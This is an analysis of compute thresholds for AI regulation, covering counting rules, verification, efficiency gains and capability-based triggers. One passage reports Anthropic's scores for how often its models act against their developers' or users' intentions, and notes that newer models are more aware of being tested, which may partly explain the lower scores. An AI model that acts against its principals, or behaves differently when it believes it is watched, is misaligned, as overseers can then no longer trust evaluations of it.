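6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a developer uses 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP on a training run before starting reinforcement learning. This is below the upper threshold, so the run needs only an anonymised report. The developer then uses another 3 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26, above the threshold. The developer has to make a full disclosure if the rule counts reinforcement learning, and otherwise stays anonymous.

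The provider would find it hard to estimate the compute used in even the first part. At 40% utilisation, the 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 51 million H100-hours, or 84 days on 25,000 chips. A provider that knew the chip-hours but not the utilisation would estimate 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP if it assumed 20% and 1.08 × 10^26 if it assumed 60%. Providers' reports therefore need to include measured utilisation, or at least a range.

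Reinforcement learning also complicates the count, because much of the compute may go into producing attempts rather than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. According to Erben and colleagues, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only 10^11 to train on the result. Suppose 80% of the reinforcement learning compute in the example went into producing answers. A rule that counted only the compute used to update the parameters would then add 6 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^25, and the total would be 7.8 × 10^25.

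Counting post-training compute would have made little difference a few years ago. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on selected examples took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, they estimate that post-training took about 20% of the total training compute.

### Three sets of counting rules

*Measuring Training Compute* gives the rules favoured by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The Commission's annex explains how to count compute for the EU AI Act. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes stricter principles that aren't tied to any particular law.

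The table applies all three to an invented project. It has the same 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training but less reinforcement learning, and it includes other work that the rules treat differently. The "teacher" is a larger model whose answers help to train the final one (distillation). Repeated computation means recalculating intermediate results because storing them would take too much memory. If the developer repeats the whole forward pass, this adds a third to pre-training compute.

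| Activity | FLOP | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Post-training | 1.5 × 10^25 | No specific rule; counted here | Counts | Counts, except work done only to reduce risks to society |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2 × 10^25 | No specific rule; left out here | Counts, including rejected samples | Counts |
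| Repeated computation | 2.4 × 10^25 | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
| Abandoned branches | 3 × 10^25 | Excluded | Excluded if they contributed only lessons for the staff | Counts |
| Training the teacher | 4 × 10^25 | No specific rule; left out here | Excluded | Counts, unless another developer released it free |
| **Total** | | **8.7 × 10^25** | **1.07 × 10^26** | **2.01 × 10^26** |

The developer would stay anonymous under the Forum's rules and have to name itself under the other two.

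The rules differ because they serve different purposes. The Forum wants to use compute as a proxy for the finished model's capability. It therefore excludes computation repeated to save memory, which doesn't improve the model, and abandoned branches, which contribute nothing to the finished model's parameters. The Forum also wants to limit paperwork, so if several versions of one model pass a threshold, it would have the developer report only the best version in each period of, say, six months.

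Casper and colleagues are more concerned that developers could leave out large parts of a project. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, the stronger model used as V3's teacher. They would count the whole project, including branches that the developer trained only to see which worked best. But they would exempt resources that other developers have released for free, because the cost of making these is often impossible to find out and anyone can already use them.

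The Commission has less freedom, since a recital to the AI Act names synthetic data and fine-tuning as part of the count. The Commission therefore counts computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, with exceptions where the contribution is indirect or hard to trace. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the computing used for all 100. It need not count the computing used to generate publicly available synthetic data, which may be indistinguishable from other public text.

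Erben and colleagues would count less of the computing used to make synthetic data. They include computing only if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. This covers generating answers during reinforcement learning, but not generating a reusable collection of synthetic textbooks. They argue that such a collection resembles human writing, for which nobody counts compute. The invented project would total 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP under their approach, which is below the upper threshold.

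Researchers disagree more sharply about whether to count compute used for safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to do less of them. Developers would have to justify each exemption in a report that auditors could check. Erben and colleagues oppose exemptions for safety training because it is often hard to separate from training that improves capabilities. Their objection is weaker for safety tests, which don't change the model, and the Commission excludes those tests.

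The difference can be even larger for combined models. If a developer builds one model from ten others that each took 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's rule adds these up and counts 10^26. Erben and colleagues would normally count only the largest of the ten, at 10^25, plus any further training, because they reason that combining models mostly draws on abilities the parts already had. The same model could be at the bottom of the lower tier or the bottom of the upper one, depending on the rule.

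The rule also has to cover post-training by a different company. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is 2.4 × 10^25, so a company that added 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning would take on those duties. A two-tier rule should say whether this company must add the original compute to its own. Otherwise neither company would have to disclose a model that took more than 10^26 FLOP in total.

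For the upper tier, the Commission's rules are the most practical choice because developers that sell in Europe already have to follow them. Adding Casper and colleagues' itemised report, in which developers list each activity separately, would let the regulator compare totals under different rules and change the rule later without asking every developer to start again.

A provider can't follow any of these rules exactly, because it can see how hard the chips worked but usually not whether they were training the final model, its teacher or an abandoned branch. If all the work in the table took place on one provider's chips, the provider might report 2 × 10^26 FLOP while the developer correctly declared 1.07 × 10^26. The lower tier therefore has to use the provider's broader total. When that total passes 10^26, the regulator should first ask for an explanation, since the total alone does not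 prove that the developer owes full disclosure.

### How much error to allow

Erben and colleagues compared both methods on 23 models and found an average difference of about 1.4 times. They would require developers to report both estimates and would take the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two multiplied together. In the earlier example, the design gives 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP. If the hardware estimate were 1.4 times lower, at 7.3 × 10^25, the mean would be 8.6 × 10^25 and the run would remain in the lower tier. (An annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which would be slightly lower.)

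The Commission lets developers choose their method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% and they document their assumptions. With that margin, any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26 FLOP could come from a run on either side of the upper threshold of 10^26. A law could let the central estimate decide the tier and require developers in this range to submit their calculations. It could instead require full disclosure from 7.7 × 10^25, which would miss fewer large runs but name some developers that never reached 10^26.

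Forecasting a run's compute adds some uncertainty, though probably less than the choice of counting rule. Erben and colleagues think a developer would usually know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins that the run will pass a threshold, when it has tested the design on a small scale and reserved the chips. Hardware failures rarely change the estimate much. During Llama 3's training, a chip failed about every three hours, but this reduced utilisation by only an estimated 1%.

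All this assumes that training has a clear beginning and end. For a model that is updated continuously, Erben and colleagues suggest that the developer notify the regulator when it commits to a programme it expects will pass the threshold within a set period.

### Checking a declared figure

Erben and colleagues distinguish verifying a declared compute figure from detecting a run that a company hasn't declared. Verifying a declared figure is easier because a regulator knows which company and run to examine.

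The body checking the figure can begin by comparing the developer's two estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Because the two thresholds are only ten times apart, the comparison can expose a gross error but can't confirm that a run is in the right tier. A developer trying to evade the rule could also supply false figures that agree with each other.

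Energy use gives a third estimate. The EU AI Act requires developers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models, and a regulator could use this to work out roughly how long the chips ran. The regulator could also compare the model's test scores with those of models with similar declared compute. An unusually good score would be a reason to investigate, but the developer might just have found a more efficient method.

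Provider records are stronger evidence because they don't come from the developer. Erben and colleagues caution that the records give only an upper limit on the size of a run, since the developer may have used some of the chips for other work. A European regulator would also have trouble obtaining the records, as about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their providers to confirm the figure.

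An auditor inside the company could go further and separate the final run from everything else. For this, the developer would need to keep:

- the number and type of chips in each phase of training
- the dates and the measured utilisation
- the number of parameters and how many were active
- the amount of data
- the method and assumptions behind the estimate

A complete log for every chip would be unwieldy. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues would accept averages for the whole cluster. An auditor could still check the averages against a sample of the original logs.

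EU officials can now do part of this checking themselves, and their new power to evaluate models applies even before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But a finished model is poor evidence of its own training compute. An evaluator with full access could count the parameters (N) but would not find a record of how many tokens the model processed in training (D), so officials have to rely on the developer's documents for D.

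A separate amendment to the AI Act, in force since July, lets the EU's AI Office carry out inspections and require companies to provide information. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes these powers in connection with certain AI systems built on general-purpose models and with systems within very large online platforms, so they don't clearly allow the Office to inspect a cluster where a developer is still training a model.

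### Finding runs that nobody declared

A regulator has no figures to compare for an undeclared run, so it has to look for companies that could have carried one out. It could require cloud providers to identify their largest customers, and keep a map of large clusters and their owners. Companies disclose some of this information themselves. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100 chips. Chip sellers could report large sales, and officials could use satellite images or electricity use to look for unknown sites. Erben and colleagues consider secret monitoring intrusive and would reserve it as a last resort for companies suspected of persistent fraud.

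The map would identify possible developers, but not their runs. Staff are more likely to know whether a cluster was training a large model or running one for customers. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues suggest secure channels that allow anonymous reports. A whistleblower may not know the exact compute, but could tell a regulator which records to request. This is one of the few methods that work equally well for rented and privately owned chips, but it depends on someone being willing to take the risk.

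*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the technical methods on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" methods have working prototypes or are already in use, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table uses the paper's ratings for the five monitoring methods. Audits and whistleblower reports have no rating because they aren't hardware methods.

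| Method | What it can show | Main gap | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider records | Chips, hours, power and network use | No data on other providers or private clusters | Currently deployable |
| Automatic classification of jobs | Whether a job looks like AI training | Untested against customers who disguise their jobs | Deployable with cooperative customers; otherwise near-term |
| Identity checks on customers | Who has access to large amounts of compute | Little coordination between providers | Near-term |
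| Power monitoring | Long periods of heavy computing at a site | Can't distinguish training from other heavy computing by itself | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
| Meters on the chips | Number of operations performed | No working prototype | Requires R&D |
| Audit of company records | Which work belonged to which model | Needs access and honest records | Not rated |
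| Whistleblower reports | Hidden runs and false records | Unpredictable and rarely precise | Not rated |

Power monitoring needs particular caution because other work can resemble AI training. Training steadily uses a lot of electricity. BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Climate simulations and financial models can also keep a large computer busy for weeks. According to the taxonomy, no published study has measured how often power monitoring would mistake such work for AI training, so a reading should prompt an inquiry rather than a penalty.

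### Developers that own their clusters

The provider's records are the most reliable method available now, but developers that own their chips, including those with some of the largest clusters, have no outside provider. xAI's Memphis site reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024 and was the first to do so, according to Erben and colleagues. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size can perform 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 in about a month. A public register of clusters would therefore show that the owner could pass the upper threshold about twelve times a year, but not whether it had done so.

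A regulator could instead seek outside evidence for most of the hardware formula. Chip sellers know how many chips they delivered, and the manufacturer publishes their peak speed. The electricity supplier's meter shows when the site was in heavy use, unless the site generates its own power. Only utilisation and the division of chips between jobs would have to come from the company's internal logs. An auditor who filed the anonymised report in place of the provider could check those logs on site and compare them with the other records.

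This would cost more than a provider's report and be less certain. The company could have moved chips to another site since buying them, and the electricity meter covers cooling and other equipment as well as computing. But an error large enough to hide a frontier run would probably leave a mismatch in at least one of the records. The regulator could also require the developer to give notice before starting a large job, so that the auditor can examine the cluster during the run instead of reconstructing the run months later.

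Meters built into the chips would eventually make it less important who owns them. One of the three designs in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each deducting completed work from an authorised allowance. Another would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This processor would be easier to protect than the scattered circuits, but a single failure could disable it, and nobody has established how much it would slow the AI chip down.

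The cheapest design would adapt counters that H100s already contain. Engineers built these counters to find faults, and the chip's control software can access them, so they offer little protection against tampering. The taxonomy classes them as suitable for domestic rules with cooperative companies, a setting closer to that of a reporting rule than to that of an arms treaty.

It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years for enough chips to have them. A regulator would therefore wait five and a half to eight years for general coverage. Even then, the meters would record only the total number of operations. An auditor would still have to decide which operations belonged to the final model and which to its teacher model or an abandoned training branch.

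## How well does training compute track what a model can do?

Even an exact count of a training run's operations gives only a rough idea of what the model will be able to do. Researchers can forecast fairly well how far a model's prediction errors will fall as training compute grows, but they can't forecast which abilities the model will gain or how dangerous those will be. Since 2024, developers have also learned to make models far more capable without much larger runs. Some of the most capable models of 2026 apparently took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

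### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws, which link training compute to loss, are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many models of different sizes. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

A language model's loss has a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. More parameters reduce one part of the loss above that floor and more training tokens reduce the other, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between the two. With the best division, the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^−0.15, where C is the training compute, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of it.

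A run at the upper threshold should have about 30% less avoidable loss than a run at the lower threshold if both developers use the same methods and equally good data. This condition matters a great deal because methods and data improve every year.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that loss also correlates reasonably well with performance on many economically valuable tasks, so regulators could estimate roughly what advance a training run would bring.

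### Abilities and dangers that loss doesn't predict

A smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden new ability. If a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, it finishes the task about 0.5% of the time at 90% accuracy per step, 8% at 95%, and 60% at 99%. Someone tracking only completed tasks would see almost no success and then a jump. To forecast the jump, researchers would need to know in advance which steps the task requires and how accuracy on each step depends on loss. Nobody knows either of these things for most dangerous tasks.

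OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has matched abilities to the loss at which they appeared. GPT-4 was the first model that could use step-by-step reasoning productively, and major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics came at a much lower loss. But he stressed that none of this was obvious beforehand, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He expects more such abilities soon, but does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

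Danger also depends on how a model behaves, and compute is no guide to that, because larger models don't necessarily behave worse. Anthropic uses automated tests to score how often its models act against their developers' or users' intentions. Among its recent models, the score fell with size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautioned that newer models are more aware that they are being tested, which may account for part of the fall.

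Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities emerge at which scale. Better data, better training after the initial run and better techniques at the time of use all raise performance, so small new models often outperform much larger old ones.

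Scores published since then support Hooker's last point. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many tests into a Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this index and GPT-5 scores 150. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, scores 129.0. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released 20 months later, scores 142.4.

Gemma has 31 billion parameters, so by the 6 × N × D formula its pre-training would have needed about 54 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Caputo estimated that leading models in early 2025 were trained on around 15 trillion tokens. With that much data, Gemma's pre-training would have taken about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Post-training would add to this, and Google may have used more data. Still, Gemma, the newer and much more capable model, was probably below the lower threshold, while the older model used almost four times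 that threshold.

### More ability from the same pre-training

Much of the recent progress came from post-training, and especially from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training rewards successful attempts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pre-training loss does not depend on this stage at all. Kaplan set OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, known as AECI. IT之家 reports the figures:

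| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly identical losses, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores well below o1 and o3. Losses were also nearly identical across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

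In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi concludes from OpenAI's graph that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period and admits that it measured loss on a small amount of data. These problems could distort the graph's comparisons between distant generations of models, but they are less likely to explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

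A rule that counts post-training compute would still understate how much that compute adds to a model's capabilities. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, and post-training took about 20% of R1's total compute. R1 scores 6.6 points higher than V3 on Epoch's index. Epoch finds that the best score among non-reasoning models has risen by 6 points a year, so DeepSeek gained more than a year's progress at that rate by using about a quarter more compute than pre-training alone. The best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

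Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to about April 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these caused the acceleration, but the models with equal losses make that explanation fairly convincing.

Training compute excludes the computing a model does when it is used. OpenAI's "Pro" models spend more computing on each answer than its standard models do. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7. The error ranges overlap, but a three-point difference would equal two to three months of progress at the current rate, and a user could buy it without another training run.

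Because of these changes, a more capable model can take less compute to train than its predecessor. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI was getting more from post-training a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, so ranking them by compute would probably have put them in the wrong order.

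### The "pretraining frontier"

Caputo's January 2025 essay predicted some of the legal consequences. The "pretraining frontier" is the highest capability that developers can reach by scaling up pre-training alone, given the data, chips and energy they can get. Caputo thought the leading companies might be close to it, because they were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs and the supply of good text was limited.

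Caputo cites an estimate that the world's stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens, 20 times what leading models then used. If a developer increases parameters and data in proportion, training on 20 times the data takes 400 times the compute, which leaves room for between two and three more tenfold increases in compute. Caputo acknowledges that others disputed whether a limit had arrived, and presents the rest of the argument as conditional on its having done so.

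If the limit does bind, leading companies can no longer stay ahead just by buying more chips, so more companies can catch up. Regulators then have to track more firms and more sources of progress, including data, new algorithms and the computation a model uses when it runs. Caputo also sees a problem with the EU AI Act's reference to the "cumulative compute" used for a model's training. Unless officials interpret that phrase very broadly, it leaves out much of what makes a reasoning model capable.

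Caputo was right that capability would become less tied to pre-training, but probably too pessimistic about pre-training. Loss began to fall quickly again with GPT-5.3 in 2026, according to thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing. Pre-training compute therefore remains one of at least two routes to greater capability, and a threshold based on it doesn't show which route a developer will take next.

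Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's pre-trained models into an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. They acknowledge that nobody knows to what extent further gains require better pre-training.

### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic efficiency also improves. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that costs 10^26 FLOP today will cost this much after t years:

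10^26 / g^t

Researchers disagree widely about g, partly because they measure different things:

- **About 3.** *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a fixed loss had halved about every eight months, which is nearly threefold a year.
- **About 6.** Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a common scale of capability instead of loss. Their range runs from 1, meaning no improvement at all, to 50.
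- **16 to 60.** Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at how cheaply later developers could match a level of capability that someone else had already reached. Followers can train on the answers of stronger models, so they may need much less compute than pioneers.

| Yearly gain (g) | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until the cost falls from 10^26 to 10^25 |
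|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 25 months |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 15 months |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 10 months |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 7 months |

Even on the lowest estimate of efficiency gains, a run that matched a capability two years after it first required full disclosure would be near the bottom of the anonymised tier. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the later run would fall below both tiers. At that rate, the cost of Heim and Koessler's $70 million run would fall in two years to about $2 million from efficiency alone, and to about $1 million with cheaper chips as well.

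A regulator could lower the threshold every year to keep covering models with a particular capability, but hundreds of companies would soon be able to afford a run that large, most of them doing nothing dangerous. The largest runs grow about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more runs that are no longer near the frontier. It has become too high for finding every model with a given ability and too low for identifying only the most advanced ones.

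Efficiency may now matter more than scale. *My picture of the present in AI* offers a guess that algorithmic progress accounts for 60% or 80% of overall progress. If compute grows fourfold a year and the gains from compute and efficiency multiply, 60% would mean that efficiency grows eightfold a year, and 80% would mean 256-fold. The lower guess fits more easily with the other estimates.

### METR's study of Anthropic

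The best outside evidence on what drives progress inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

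The data went far beyond what any reporting law requires. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the report at length, and the quoted passages list test scores for unreleased models, training compute by type of work, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and surveys, and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

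In its main measurement, METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which would be about two years of earlier progress in one year. The data included three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released, so public information alone would have given a less complete picture.

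The result depends on how the analyst sets up the comparison. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure arose either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

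METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, which matters for a rule based on compute. Compute could still have grown at its old rate and contributed as much as before, with something else producing the extra speed. METR thought most of the extra speed, perhaps 80%, came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

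A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by efficiency. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold. Doubling the pace of capability gains would square this to 144-fold. If compute still grew fourfold, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold a year, and a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP would need 2.8 × 10^24 a year later. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the pace, efficiency growth would run from about 6-fold to more than 400-fold a year, so the 36-fold figure is not a forecast. The calculation also assumes that every gain at the frontier reduces the compute needed for smaller runs by the same factor, which may not be true.

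Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from its report of about 100 pages. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made the study harder to verify but argued that publishing the causes would give others a roadmap for going faster. METR acknowledged when it released the report that the redactions forced the public to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal.

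METR cautions that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to test. Staff estimated large gains in their own productivity, but METR found these estimates hard to interpret. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration within a year, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as more data arrived.

The doubling is therefore uncertain, but the finding on compute is one of METR's firmest. An official who received only the sizes of Anthropic's training runs would have seen no sign of the acceleration.

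### Frontier models below 10^26

In March 2025 Anthropic corrected the academic Ethan Mollick, telling him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). It added that future models would be much bigger. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year still took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less.

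This total apparently includes reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the statement and says McCandlish clarified this on X. A commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, quotes McCandlish as saying that the models include "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Nesov notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, given the word "most". Anthropic gave no figures for each model, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the statement. It's also unclear how Anthropic counted work such as training a larger model to teach a smaller one, which some counting rules would include.

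If the statement is correct, most of Anthropic's models of that year would have stayed in the anonymised tier of a two-tier rule, including some that were among the most capable in the world at release. The government would have received no test results for these models and no account of their safeguards.

American laws with the same threshold have a similar gap. California requires a report at release only for models above 10^26 FLOP, so Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without a report. The law probably still covers the company because of its largest models. A competitor that reached the same capability without training any model above 10^26 FLOP would not meet the compute test in California, New York or the FRONTIER Act. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover more of these models, though a model trained with "far less" than 10^26 could also fall below 10^25.

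Proposals for international limits are more vulnerable to errors in estimating compute needs, because they depend on finding every large cluster. backslashN cites Plan A, which would publish new algorithms on the assumption that governments could monitor all the computing needed to use them. If frontier models need less compute than governments expected, a secret project could hide more easily. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities take. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so an equally capable model would still need about 10^26 FLOP.

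### Do the largest runs still get there first?

A defender of compute thresholds can accept most of this evidence and still argue that new abilities appear first in the largest runs, because well-funded developers can use efficient methods too, and on a larger scale. The government would then see each new ability early through the upper tier's disclosures, and it would matter less that others could later reproduce it with less compute.

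The effect of compute is easiest to see within one family of models, where the developer, methods and data are nearly the same. Llama 3.1 came in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, which score 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0 on Epoch's index. The largest scores 13.6 points higher than the smallest and, if all three used equal amounts of data, took about 50 times as much compute. That is about 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At the current rate of 14 points a year, the frontier gains 8 points in about seven months, so a developer at the lower threshold with methods seven months newer could match one at the upper threshold.

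Larger models do not always score higher. In early 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet three days before OpenAI released the larger GPT-4.5, and Claude scored 141.8 to GPT-4.5's 137.6. OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier. The developers had found a better use for their compute than a bigger pre-training run, so an official who watched only for the largest run would have looked at the wrong model.

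The evidence from 2026 is more favourable to the argument. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses the jump in capability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and names a larger training run as one likely cause. It quotes Ryan Greenblatt's speculation, based on Anthropic's total computing supply, that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. If so, the run was ten times the upper threshold, and a requirement to give notice before training would have covered it. But the analysis found no reliable compute figures for recent models, and notes that the long-term trend would predict about 10^27 FLOP anyway.

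Such a lead may not last long. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, the highest score on Epoch's index at the time, and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 about six weeks later, well within the margin of error. Nesov thinks Opus 5 may have been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, full disclosure would have applied to Fable but not to Opus. Disclosure about Fable would still have given officials useful advance notice, since they could have used its test results to decide what to look for in Opus. But they would have needed some other trigger to require Opus's developer to test for it.

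## Would a trigger based on capability work better?

A law could use tests of the model itself instead of an estimate. Under a capability-based trigger, a duty would apply to any model that reaches a set score on a test of a dangerous ability, however much compute its developer used. This would cover a small model that can break into computer networks but not a large, harmless one. However, a model can't be tested until it exists, and the two-tier rule is meant to inform governments before then.

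### Ability, test, score and duty

To write a trigger based on capability, lawmakers have to choose a dangerous ability, a test for it, a threshold score, and what developers must do when a model reaches that score. For cyberattacks, the ability might be finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help. The test might count how many of 100 programs with hidden flaws the model can break into. If it broke into at least 30, its developer would have to make a full disclosure.

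A capability trigger can detect only the abilities it tests for, so a cyber test gives no warning about biological weapons. There is also little science to guide the choice of score. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) says that thresholds are central to the EU AI Act and to the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, but that it remains unclear which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

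Chance also affects the result. A model that succeeds on 30% of such programs in the long run would usually score between 21 and 39 on a test of 100, so two equally capable models could easily fall on different sides of the capability threshold.

Test conditions can affect a model's score more than chance does. Suppose a model breaks into each program on one attempt in ten. It would score about 10% with one attempt per program and about 65% with ten independent attempts. If a law set a threshold score without specifying the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget, the developer could choose conditions that gave the result it wanted.

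### The case for testing, and the cost to small developers

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, made an early case for a capability trigger in its 2024 *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, a response to the Commerce Department's plan for quarterly reports. It agreed that the government should collect information about the AI industry, but objected to compute as the trigger because a model trained with less compute could perform better and be more dangerous than one trained with more. It wanted performance thresholds that change as models and risks change. Draft guidelines from another part of the Commerce Department already judged risk by capability, so the change would also have made the department more consistent.

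This objection to compute has since grown stronger, because Anthropic apparently trained frontier models below 10^26 FLOP. A capability trigger is less developed, though. The comments don't name a test or a score, and the proposed rule asked companies about their plans for the next six months, which could include models that don't exist yet and so can't be tested.

The Center also worried about open-source projects, where it is often unclear who owns a model. A capability-based trigger could make this problem worse. If several volunteers improve a free model in turn until it passes the score, lawmakers would have to decide which of them must report it.

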